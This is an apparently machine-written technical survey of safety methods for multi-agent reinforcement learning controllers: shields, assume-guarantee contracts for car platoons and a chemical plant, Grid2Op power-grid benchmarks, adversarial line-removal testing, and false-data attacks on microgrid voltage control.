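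Losing one communication link can be worse than losing all of them. Suppose three inverters share g = ½(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)², and each keeps using the last reading it received when a link fails. If every link fails, each target depends only on the inverter's own voltage and decreases with it, so the condition holds. Now suppose only the link between the first two fails, the first two voltages rise by 1, and the third falls by 1. For each of the first two inverters, its own rise and the third's fall cancel out, so its target stays the same. The third inverter receives both rises, which outweigh its own fall, so it lowers its target by 1 although its own voltage has fallen. The sum is 0 + 0 + (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the condition fails. Yuan and colleagues treat communication faults as bounded errors, which would keep the deviation bounded here too. But the bound grows with the error, and an old reading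 can be wrong by as much as the voltage has moved since the link failed. A simple precaution would be for all the inverters in a group to switch to local policies as soon as any link in the group fails, if they can detect the failure without that link.

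## Chemical plant and vehicle platoon: safety from promises between agents

The voltage results depend on a property of distribution lines that other physical systems may lack. Shields, which block any action not proved safe in the plant model, don't require that property. Engineers can compute a shield for any system small enough to search exhaustively, but systems with many agents are rarely that small. Recent work therefore gives each agent its own small shield and links the shields through promises. A promise is a condition that one agent's shield enforces and that the designers of other shields can assume holds.

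### Computing a shield

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation as a game with two players. The agent picks an action, and then the environment, which stands for everything the agent does not control, picks the worst possible response. The agent wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. A program solves the game backwards:

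1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The unmarked states are the winning region. In each of them, at least one action keeps the system inside the region whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that do this, so it is a winning strategy for the game.

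In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary one at 0, 2 or 4 metres per second. Each second it slows by 2 m/s, holds its speed or speeds up by 2 m/s, and it travels at the average of its old and new speeds. A gap of 0 is a crash. At 2 m/s with a gap of 1 metre, the car crashes even if it brakes, so the program marks that state as unsafe. At 4 m/s, braking takes 3 metres, so the program also marks all gaps up to 3 metres. On the next pass it marks 4 m/s with a gap of 4 metres, because braking there leads to 2 m/s with a gap of 1 metre. Further passes mark no new states. The car is safe at 2 m/s with a gap of at least 2 metres, and at 4 m/s with a gap of at least 5 metres.

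Now suppose the car is moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 5 metres. The shield permits braking and coasting. It forbids accelerating, which would leave the car at 4 m/s with a gap of 2 metres, too close to avoid a crash whatever it did next.

Engineers can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden choice. Könighofer and colleagues note that the list is simple to add to several standard learning algorithms, while replacement works with any algorithm but can slow learning if the agent earns rewards for actions it did not take. Both methods protect the agent during training as well as in operation.

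### Why one shield for everyone is impractical

The time to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but every added variable multiplies the number of states. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a platoon of cars whose speeds range from −10 (reversing) to 20 m/s and whose gaps must stay below 200 metres. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, two cars have about 51,000 states. A third car adds a speed and a gap, which multiplies the total by about 3,200, to 160 million. Ten cars have about 6 × 10³² states.

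A central shield for the whole system also needs access to the full state at runtime. But it can permit more actions, because it can let one car do something risky while restricting the others. Brorholt and colleagues give up that flexibility so that the agents don't have to communicate.

### A promise from the car behind

The cars in the platoon are numbered from back to front. The leader drives at random, and each of the other cars has an agent that observes that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. If two cars touch, they are damaged and stop. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

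Giving each agent a shield that keeps its own gap within the limits works only for the rearmost car. Any other car might be rammed from behind, and a damaged car can no longer control its gap to the car in front, which may reverse into it. In the game that defines the shield, the environment controls the car behind and can ram at any moment, so the agent has no winning strategy. A sensor for the gap behind would not help, since the agent still could not stop the car behind from ramming it.

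What the calculation leaves out is that the car behind has a shield too. Assume-guarantee reasoning supplies this fact. Let ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ mean that component C guarantees G as long as A holds, and let dᵢ be the gap in front of car i. The argument for the platoon then begins

⟨no assumption⟩ car 1 ⟨0 < d₁ < 200⟩

⟨0 < d₁ < 200⟩ car 2 ⟨0 < d₂ < 200⟩

and continues forwards, each car relying on the promises of the cars behind it.

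Under the general rule, the designers order the agents from 1 to n and give each a promise φᵢ. To compute the shield of agent i, they remove from the model all behaviour that the shields for φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ would prevent, and solve the remaining game using only the variables that agent i observes. If every agent has a shield, and the shields together allow at least one joint action in every state, all the promises hold at once, and so does any requirement that follows from them.

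The proof goes through the agents in order. Shield 1 enforces φ₁ whatever the other agents do. Shield 2 enforces φ₂ as long as φ₁ holds, which shield 1 ensures, and so on to agent n. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which each of two agents is proved safe only by assuming the other is.

An agent that observes only part of the state may treat an observation as safe only if every full state consistent with it is safe. Suppose two agents each control a switch, and the only unsafe state is the one with both switches on. An agent that observes only its own switch must keep it off, because the other might be on.

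All this coordination happens at design time. The agents exchange no messages during operation, so they don't depend on a communication link that could fail or carry an attacker's forged messages.

### Results for the platoon

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars with the full range of gaps, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. Lowering the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres makes the model about 16 times smaller. With this smaller model, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, and separate shields took 3 seconds. A separate shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds. Because the cars are identical, that one shield serves all nine followers in a platoon of ten.

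They then trained the nine policies one after another, which they call cascading learning. Each policy is scored by the sum of its gaps over 100 seconds, and a lower score is better, so cars should drive closer together. Because of the promises, a car's observations depend on the car in front of it but no longer on the car behind. Training can therefore start at the front, and each later policy trains behind cars that already drive as they will in operation.

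The shielded policies reached a total cost of 26,435, which corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres. They never violated the requirement in 1,000 test episodes. A single shielded policy that controlled all nine cars did little better than a random baseline with a cost of 71,871, probably because it had too many joint actions to explore.

Without shields, a standard MARL algorithm called MAPPO found a policy with a lower cost, 16,854. Brorholt and colleagues inspected it and found that the cars drive very close together, at the risk of a crash. Training added a penalty of 1,600 for every step after the platoon reached an unsafe state, but driving close together could still lower the total cost. Higher penalties did not help; the researchers had started at 100 and doubled the penalty until safety began to get worse. Other MAPPO runs often ended with costs above 100,000. An operator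 who compared controllers by cost alone would have chosen the best MAPPO policy over the safe ones.

### Results for the plant

The plant is a simulated network of ten production units that supply two consumers. Each unit has a 50-litre store and three inputs, which carry either free material from other units or material bought from outside suppliers at varying prices. Every half second, each unit's agent opens or closes its inputs. (Brorholt and colleagues count nine actions per agent, although three on/off valves have only eight settings.) The agent cannot stop material from flowing out, and it observes only its unit's volume and a shared clock. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which serve the consumers, must not run empty.

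Unit 9 cannot meet that requirement alone, because it has one outside supplier and its consumer may draw through two outlets at once. Brorholt and colleagues therefore assign every unit a promise that it will never run empty. Units 1 to 3 draw from outside suppliers, and their promises require no assumptions about other units. The promises of units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 keep theirs, and so on down the network.

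This works because a unit that opens all its inputs can always keep up with its outlets, provided that its suppliers have not run dry. Each open connection carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second, varying at random, so three inputs deliver at least 6.45 litres per second and two outlets take at most 6.30.

Computing all the shields took less than a second, because the plant needs only two designs, one for units with a single outlet and one for units with two. A central shield was out of reach. The cost in this case is the money spent on outside material:

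| Training method | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Shielded, one agent at a time | 172 |
| Unshielded (MAPPO) | 291 |
| Shielded, one policy for all units | 292 |

The safe policies also have the lowest cost here, 41% below that of the best unshielded policy. The shields alone do not explain this reduction, because the last row uses the same shields and its cost is as high as with no shields. The reduction depends on training the agents one at a time, from unit 10 back to unit 1. The shields make that order possible by cutting each unit's dependence on the units that supply it.

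### Promises that depend on one another

The agents cannot always be ordered so that each promise relies only on earlier ones. On a circular road, for example, every car has another behind it, so every car's promise relies on another car's.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow such loops by checking all the promises together. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Each promise becomes a monitor that records whether the agent has broken it. A program first lists every combination of physical state and monitor states in which no promise is broken. For each combination, it looks for one set of permitted actions per agent such that every joint choice from these sets leads to a combination still on the list. It removes the combinations for which no such sets exist and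 repeats the search until the list stops shrinking. The program certifies the contract if the starting state is still on the list.

This circular reasoning is sound because it proceeds by induction over time. All the promises hold at the start. Whenever they all hold, no joint action the shields permit can break any of them at the next step, so they always hold.

Their introductory example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The team's reward is highest for (1,0). A central shield could permit all three safe pairs. If each agent instead has its own shield, which must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both shields permit only 0, as with the two switches, and the team loses its best joint action. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either action, which makes (1,0) available again but rules out (0,1).

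The ordered rule would also work for this example, because agent 2 can keep its promise without assuming anything, but the circular road example does need circular reasoning.

Brorholt and colleagues write their promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues automate part of this. Their program tries combinations of short temporal formulas and keeps the ones it can certify. During training, a selection algorithm tries out the certified contracts and favours those that bring the team more reward, switching only between episodes so that every episode runs under a single proof. They tested this on six simulated tasks:

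| Task | Combinations tried | Certified | Do ordinary separate shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Joint foraging | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Routing on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Doors held open by pressure plates | 2 | 1 | No |

In the last task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. No separate shield can guarantee this, since an agent might step off its plate. The crossing is safe under a contract in which the two agents promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

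Where ordinary separate shields exist, contracts earned more reward than those shields, and the results approached those of a shielded policy that controls all agents centrally. Adalat and colleagues also prove that contracts sacrifice no reward if one of the certified contracts permits the best safe policy, but the search is not guaranteed to find such a contract. None of the 15 algorithms they compare uses ordered promises, so the experiments do not show how often circular promises are needed.

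The larger drawback is that the certification runs on the joint state of all agents, which Brorholt and colleagues set out to avoid. The test platoon has three cars, speeds of at most 2 m/s and gaps below 20 metres, which gives about 3,000 combinations of speeds and safe gaps, compared with 160 million for three cars in the earlier study. So far, only the ordered rule scales, though the circular rule covers more kinds of dependence on much smaller systems.

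The later paper *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses "contract" differently, to mean a promise to complete a subtask within a time limit and with a required probability. The trained teams completed every final test episode in three grid-world tasks, and comparable methods needed 7 to 11 times as much training time. These contracts have little bearing on safety because they do not forbid any state along the way, and the success rates are estimates from trial runs, "not certified lower bounds". They could matter for recovery, though, because any agent that satisfies a contract can replace another without changes to the rest of the team. Klukas and Neary reassign subtasks this way during training, but do not test reassignment after a breakdown in operation.

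### Hand-written promises, finite models and wrong models

If a promise is badly chosen, the shield calculation fails visibly and somebody has to try again. A promise that is too weak leaves the agents that rely on it without a shield, and one that is too strong leaves the agent that makes it without one. A mistake in the requirement itself is more dangerous, because the proof will then establish the wrong thing. Automatic search still requires human input. Adalat and colleagues combine formulas built from conditions such as "follows conservatively" or "yields to the other train", which people had to define for each task.

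The proofs also apply only to models with a finite number of states, while real speeds and volumes vary continuously. Suppose a car is moving at 4.6 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, and the software rounds its speed to 4. The shield from the earlier example treats this state as safe, but braking from 4.6 m/s takes 5.3 metres, so the car crashes. A sound method has to consider every speed and gap within a grid cell, which is hard for complicated dynamics. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, instead simulate a sample of points from each cell. They say this approach cannot give hard guarantees, although their tests gave strong statistical evidence that the shields were safe.

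Even an exact calculation guarantees safety only if the model is accurate. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 8 metres instead of 4 to stop from 4 m/s, but the shield will still let it travel at that speed with a gap of 5 metres. The plant has even less room for error, because its worst-case supply exceeds its worst-case demand by only 0.15 litres per second. A 2.3% drop in the minimum flow through each input, perhaps from a worn pump, would use up that margin. The shield would not detect the drop, because each agent assumes the flow rates rather than measuring them.

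Some later work relaxes the need for a perfect model. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* describes a shield that estimates the probabilities of events while the agent learns. The shield becomes less cautious as the estimates improve, but its designers must still know in advance which events are possible.

Faulty sensors and valves are difficult to account for. A model that omits them is too optimistic, but if every sensor may fail at any moment, usually no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues suggest giving faults a probability and permitting an action if the remaining risk, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible, stays within a limit. That limit applies to each decision separately. In their example, the agent can take a risky action at each of four steps, with a 10% chance of failure each time. A shield with a limit of 10% always permits the action, because the agent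 can act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times fails with a probability of 34%.

### When one unit of the plant fails

Suppose a production unit breaks down, or an attacker takes over its agent, and it runs dry. The damage to the proof spreads only in the direction of the promises. The plant appears to have four layers, each relying on the ones before it:

| Unit that fails | Guarantees that still hold | Guarantees that may be lost |
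|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | The other two in this layer | Units 4 to 10 |
| 4 or 5 | Units 1 to 3 and the other in this layer | Units 6 to 10 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | Units 1 to 5 and the other two in this layer | Units 9 and 10 |
| 9 or 10 | All other units | None, but a consumer loses supply |

The right-hand column shows the worst case. A unit keeps its guarantee if no chain of pipes leads from the failed unit to it. Units upstream of the failure are unaffected because the designers computed these units' shields assuming that the outlets might draw the maximum at any time.

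Only the promise never to run empty is at stake. Any unit can avoid overflowing by closing its own inputs, so a hostile agent upstream can starve the units below it but cannot flood them. It can, however, choose the worst moment, such as a peak in demand. (A real plant would also have conventional interlocks, which shut equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit.)

Supply can continue for a time after the guarantee is lost. If one of unit 9's suppliers runs dry, the unit's two remaining inputs deliver at least 4.30 litres per second against a demand of up to 6.30. In the worst case, a full store empties in 25 seconds. With average flows, two inputs match two outlets, so the store might last much longer. Unit 9's agent does not observe its suppliers, so it would detect only that its own volume was falling. Once the volume leaves the winning region, the shield has no safe action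 to offer. Könighofer and colleagues say that designers must define a fallback for this case, such as the least risky action available.

A unit with one outlet can lose one of its three inputs and still meet its demand of at most 3.15 litres per second. The existing shield cannot guarantee this, because it may let the unit open only the dead input and one other. A shield computed in advance for the loss of any one input would require all three valves to be open when the volume is low, which would keep the unit from running empty.

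The platoon has the same weakness in a less obvious place, the rear. Each promise depends on that of the car behind, so a fault in the rearmost car can void the guarantees of all the followers ahead. A fault in the follower nearest the leader voids only that car's guarantee, as long as the car stays within the modeled speeds and accelerations.

With circular promises, a single failure can invalidate the proof for every agent, because each one relies on all the others. In the two-agent example, the cautious separate shields make both agents choose 0, so the joint action is still safe if one of them breaks down and chooses 1. Under the contract, agent 1 may be choosing 1 when agent 2 breaks its promise, which makes the joint action unsafe. The actions that Adalat and colleagues recover for the team are safe only while every agent works properly, so in this example the cautious shields come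 closer to the grid's N-1 criterion.

Designers can include that criterion in the calculation by adding failures to the environment's possible moves. For unit 9, the program would then report that no shield exists, since the two inputs left after a failure cannot cover two outlets. With a fourth input, three would remain after any single loss, and the guarantee would still hold. The same method can handle a deadline for recovery. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a rule such as "every request must be answered within five time units" is a safety property, which a shield can enforce by treating a clock as one more variable. Neither the platoon study nor the plant study includes failures or deadlines of this kind, and each one added would make the game larger.

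## Transmission grid operation: what simulation benchmarks show

Shields and promises need a model small enough for a program to search in full. The transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, is far too large for that, so nearly all the evidence about learned grid controllers comes from simulations.

### Overloads, cascades and switching

Every line has a thermal limit. A line that carries more than its limit heats up and sags towards the ground, so protection equipment or an operator disconnects it to prevent damage. Its power then shifts to other lines and may overload those too. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a flow of 240 megawatts, so that each carries 80. If a storm takes out one line, or a policy disconnects one by mistake, the other two must carry 120 each, and a cascade can begin.

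A controller can relieve an overload by having one power station produce less and another more (redispatch), or by reducing the output of a wind or solar farm (curtailment). Both are expensive. Changing the grid's topology, its pattern of connections, costs almost nothing because it takes only a remote switching command. The controller can disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation. In the simulated grids, each substation has two busbars, conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect. The controller splits a substation by moving some of these elements to the other busbar, which turns one connection point into two and changes the routes the power takes.

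The number of possible arrangements makes grid topology hard to optimize. A substation with seven elements and two busbars has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count once. With seventeen elements, the latter count rises to 65,536. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that conventional optimizers scale poorly because the problem combines on/off choices with non-linear physics. Many also treat the problem as a single snapshot, although each decision affects later ones.

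### The simulator and the competitions

RTE, the French transmission operator, built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator of grid operation. In each step, which represents five minutes, demand and renewable output change, the controller acts, and Grid2Op computes the new flows with the non-linear power-flow equations. It disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps, depending on the benchmark. After a line or substation changes, the controller must wait before changing it again.

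A run ends when a load or generator loses its connection or when generation cannot meet demand. The usual score is survival, the share of the planned steps that the controller completes. If the grid blacks out after one week of a four-week run, the controller scores 25%. Because the run stops at the first loss of supply, survival cannot measure how quickly a controller would restore service.

Grid2Op can also remove lines, either for maintenance, which controllers see in advance, or without warning, through a component called the opponent. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) proposed the opponent because simulating every single-line loss during operation takes too much computing. In the 2020 competition that *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) uses as a benchmark, the opponent picked lines almost at random. Surviving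 such an opponent is weaker than meeting the N-1 criterion, because the opponent may never remove the line that matters most.

The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions took place between 2019 and 2023, on grids with 14 to 118 substations. Most successful entries combined a learned policy with hand-written rules. These entries took no action while the load on every line was below a threshold, reconnected lines when possible, and simulated the policy's preferred actions before choosing one. Some successful entries used no learning. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network combined with tree search won in 2022, but a brute-force search came second. The team behind that search had also tried reinforcement learning and got no better results. The third-placed program simulated a fixed list of 1,000 randomly selected actions at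 each step and took the best.

### Dividing the grid among agents

Competition entries used different inputs, action lists and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Two later benchmarks standardize these choices. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides 39 tasks for a single agent on grids with 14, 36 and 118 substations. Staff of RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany contributed to it. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the same grids among several agents. Its contributors come from MIT, RTE and other research institutions in France and the United States.

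MARL2Grid-TR gives each agent a region with strong internal connections and few links to the outside. The 14-bus grid (a bus here is a substation) has three agents, the 36-bus grid four and the 118-bus grid eleven. In the decentralized setting, an agent observes its own substations and some data about the lines connecting them to its neighbours. The number of possible actions varies widely between agents. On the 118-bus grid, one agent with five substations has 65,706 possible actions, while another with six has 52. To change generation, local agents control renewable output and batteries, and one further agent adjusts conventional generators across the whole grid.

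### How long the policies keep the grid running

In RL2Grid, a policy trained with PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, kept the 14-bus grid running for 74% of a month. It chose from 50 preselected switching actions. Adding a rule to take no action while every line was below 95% of its limit raised survival to 99%. On the larger grids, no combination of algorithm and rule exceeded 29%.

MARL2Grid-TR compares PPO with MAPPO, its multi-agent version, on two years of test data:

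| Controller | Switching, 14 buses | Generation, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnect lines by rule | – | 34% |
| One agent (PPO) | 38% | 67% |
| Several agents (MAPPO) | 79% | 58% |
| MAPPO, no loss of load or splitting of the grid allowed | 19% | – |
| MAPPO, limit on total overloads | 4% | – |

Much of MAPPO's lead in the switching task, which Marchesini and colleagues present as a benefit of decentralization, may come from the shorter list of actions each agent has when the grid is divided. PPO did almost as well in RL2Grid when it had only 50 actions to choose from. In the generation task, where the number of actions is manageable, the single agent did better once fully trained.

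MAPPO's success with switching did not carry over to the 118-bus grid, where it survived close to 0% of the run. Doing nothing survived 29% of the run in the generation tests on that grid, so the learned switching was apparently worse than taking no action. The "do nothing below the threshold" rule, which helped single agents, cut multi-agent survival on the 14-bus grid to about 20%. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gave the agents too few chances to practise coordinated moves.

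The safety constraints work through penalties that grow during training while the policy violates them. Unlike a shield, these penalties do not block any action. The first constraint, against losing load or splitting the grid, adds no new requirement, because either event already ends the run and a policy that always avoided both would survive every run. A stricter safety requirement therefore does not explain the drop from 79% to 19%. The penalty seems to have interfered with learning, and the policies tended to settle on a single switching change. In RL2Grid, policies trained with constraints overloaded lines more severely than policies trained without them.

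The best result on the 14-bus grid comes from a controller that plans ahead. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a board-game program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their controller kept the grid running for 98.43% of the month, compared with 91.8% for the best PPO variant and 10.5% for doing nothing. MARL2Grid-TR reports 18% for doing nothing, so the tests differ and the two studies' percentages are only roughly comparable. With a different reward, the search kept the grid running for 7,220 of 8,064 steps without guidance from a learned policy and 7,250 with it. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient, and suggest that the search and the hand-written rules may matter more than the learned policy.

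### A coordinator that chooses among proposals

In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, tested a compromise between single-agent and multi-agent control. When the load on a line exceeds 95% of its limit, an agent for each region, such as a substation, proposes a new arrangement of its connections. A coordinator then selects one of the proposals based on their content and the state of the grid. In earlier designs, the coordinator picked the substation first, so it had to predict what that substation's agent would do.

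The regional agents can be learned policies or "greedy" programs, which simulate each available action one step ahead and propose the one that leaves the lowest maximum line load. De Mol and colleagues tested both on the 14-bus grid, with and without an opponent that repeatedly removes one of four lines for four hours. The table gives the average number of steps survived out of 8,064:

| Controller | No surprise outages | Surprise outages |
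|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,528 | 350 |
| One learned agent | 6,744 | 517 |
| One greedy program | 7,717 | 622 |
| Greedy regional agents, learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |
| Learned regional agents, learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |

Coordination helps, especially with outages. But even the best controller lasts less than four days of a 28-day run with outages, although the opponent disconnects only one line at a time. The figures also favour the controllers, because they show only each design's best training run, as judged on validation data. With outages, de Mol and colleagues could finish training the greedy design in only two of ten attempts.

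They also removed every arrangement that leaves a busbar with a single line, which cut the list from 178 actions to 73. The shorter list guarantees that each busbar in use still has a line after any one line is lost. It doesn't prevent overloads, and the grid can still split in two, because two groups of substations can satisfy the rule while being joined by only one line.

Both multi-agent studies simulate line outages, but neither tests the loss of an agent. In the coordinated design, losing the coordinator would stop all switching.

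### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a future controller completes every test run. Let p be the true probability that a run ends in a blackout. The probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean runs therefore support an upper bound of about 0.3% per run.

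A 0.3% blackout rate per run allows one blackout in about 26 years if runs last 28 days, but one in less than three years if they last three days. Safety standards state their targets per hour or per demand, so a tester has to convert the per-run result before comparing it with them.

The rule assumes independent runs. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 recorded months, each replayed 20 times with small changes. If the replays of a month always succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 6%. If the replays are only partly dependent, a rough correction is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replays per month and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, and the bound is about 3%.

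The two years of test data in MARL2Grid-TR contain only 26 separate 28-day periods. Even if a policy survived all of them and neighbouring months were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11%. Researchers could generate more data because the data are synthetic, but every new month would rest on the same assumptions about weather and demand.

Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulator. If the real grid can also fail in a way that the simulator leaves out, with probability q per run, the bound becomes 0.3% + q, and the test provides no information about q. Grid2Op handles voltage control itself instead of leaving it to the policy. It also omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection equipment, as Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge. A switching action could therefore cause trouble in the first second even if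 it looks harmless five minutes later.

Current policies fall well short of surviving every run, and average survival can hide how often they fail. Zetto and colleagues report an average of 98.43%, which could result if about 3% of runs failed halfway through. But they also report a standard deviation of 515 steps, which suggests that roughly 6% of runs or more ended early, since fewer failures could not produce both figures. The average is also probably somewhat optimistic, because it was calculated from the peaks that four training runs reached.

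### Searching for failures

Random tests estimate how often a policy fails. Falsification searches for failures, using the result of each trial to choose a more damaging one. It can find rare failures with far fewer trials, but it gives no failure rate because its trials are skewed towards bad conditions.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that is rewarded for removing lines in ways that reduce the grid controller's reward. It could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and at most once every 50 steps. They tested it on the winning controller from a 2020 competition, in three-day runs on a 36-bus grid. Undisturbed, the controller completed all 864 steps. It lasted 104 steps on average when lines were removed at random, and 7 steps (35 minutes)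 against the trained opponent.

The opponent does not need access to the policy it attacks. One trained against the winner of another 2020 competition also reduced the third-placed entry's survival from 451 steps to 98. The winner was more fragile, surviving 790 steps undisturbed but only 18 under the same attack.

A search that finds no failure proves nothing, because it may have been too weak or looked in the wrong place. An opponent that had trained against a poor baseline controller left that same strong entry running for 444 steps, not 18. A tester with only this opponent would have judged the policy to be much more robust than it is. Trying everything is not an option either. With about ten lines to choose from and up to 17 attacks in three days, there are some 10¹⁷ sequences of attacks even if the timing is fixed. (Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions could serve as a proof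 because it covered every case in a rounded model.)

Failures found by a search are useful for training. Pan and colleagues trained the stronger entry further against their learned opponent, and the entry's survival under attack rose from 46 steps to 333. It also completed all ten undisturbed test runs, though ten runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below about 26%. The opponent stayed fixed during this training, so a new opponent might find other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, which makes sense for comparing policies, but the N-1 criterion covers those lines too.

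*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies a similar search to the policy's measurements. The simulated opponents alter the readings the policy receives, to imitate sensor faults or cyberattacks, but leave the grid itself unchanged. The paper measures resilience by the size and duration of the drop in reward, so a high score means that the policy's performance recovers, not necessarily that customers get their supply back.

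### No proof yet, and a dispatcher who decides

None of these studies proves that a learned switching policy is safe in a closed loop, even on the 14-bus grid. No published proof appears to cover a full-size grid, which may have thousands of buses. The 118-bus grid has a state of 4,460 numbers and a full list of more than 70,000 switching actions, compared with 5 inputs and 5 possible outputs for the collision avoidance networks. A closed-loop proof would also have to account for non-linear power flows over thousands of steps.

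Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, consider formal verification too slow for use during training. They instead restart some training runs from states in which the policy previously broke a limit. This made policies safer and more effective on a six-substation grid where the agent adjusts generation, but it doesn't prove anything about them. The learning-based methods in the survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) include hierarchies of policies, coordinated agents, and a language model combined with a safety-oriented learning algorithm. These are also ways to build or train a controller, and none proves anything about the result.

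The alternative is to keep the policy advisory. In the workflow that Tjhay and colleagues describe, the policy shows a human dispatcher a recommended action, the action's predicted effect, and the policy's confidence. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or use conventional power-flow tools to look for another action. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing policies offline first and then in shadow mode, where a policy runs alongside the operators but its decisions have no effect. They also suggest adding safety filters before any wider use.

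A dispatcher can only help if there is time to act. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the grid became unstable six steps, or half an hour, after the opponent cut a line. The 2021 L2RPN competition therefore rewarded programs for calling a human before a failure they could not prevent. An alarm scored points only if it came in good time, and it scored more if it named the correct area out of three. Each program had a limited budget for alarms, so it could not score well by raising them constantly. The survival figures from RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR are for policies acting alone, so they don't show how many blackouts a dispatcher would prevent.

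## Microgrids under attack and failure: what has been shown about resilience

A microgrid that has disconnected from the main grid must regulate its own voltage, and its inverters usually do this in two layers. Primary control, inside each inverter, responds almost immediately to local measurements but leaves the voltage somewhat off its normal value. Secondary control then adjusts each inverter's voltage reference, the voltage it is set to produce, until the microgrid's voltage returns to normal. In cooperative designs, the inverters exchange measurements for secondary control, so false data at one inverter can cause others to set the wrong reference.

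### False readings and altered references

*Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) tests a cooperative learned controller on a simulated 14-bus microgrid with six inverters. The controller worked satisfactorily in normal operation but became unstable in two scenarios, one in which the agents received false measurements and one in which an attacker altered the voltage references. The abstract does not give the size of the voltage deviations, and neither scenario involves lost communication.

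Altered references do not always have this effect. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes real-time simulations of linked microgrids in which the experimenters tampered with the references of the inverters that set the grid's voltage. The learned controllers brought voltages back within limits, apparently while the tampering continued. Without these controllers, the inverters became unstable when all of these references dropped at once. The results are evidence of recovery only from the disturbances simulated.

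A microgrid could also switch to a simpler controller when it detects false data. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) suggests that this would fail against subtle corruption, which degraded control in its simulations of a single learned controller without alerting conventional monitoring. Gross sensor errors left the controller without usable information about the grid, but operators could detect them easily. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (2024) uses multi-agent learning to prepare a defence against kinds of false data its designers do not know in advance. Better detection would make a fallback useful against more attacks, but the fallback controller would still have to restore the voltage.

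### Learned controllers compared with conventional ones

Learned controllers can also withstand false data better than conventional ones. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, simulated a microgrid with four generators and let an attacker shift voltage readings by up to 10%. They tried four attacks on each controller. The table gives the largest voltage deviation, averaged over 50 runs, as a share of the normal voltage:

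| Voltage controller | Least harmful attack | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with neighbours' readings | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| Conventional, own readings only | 10.5% | 13.3% |
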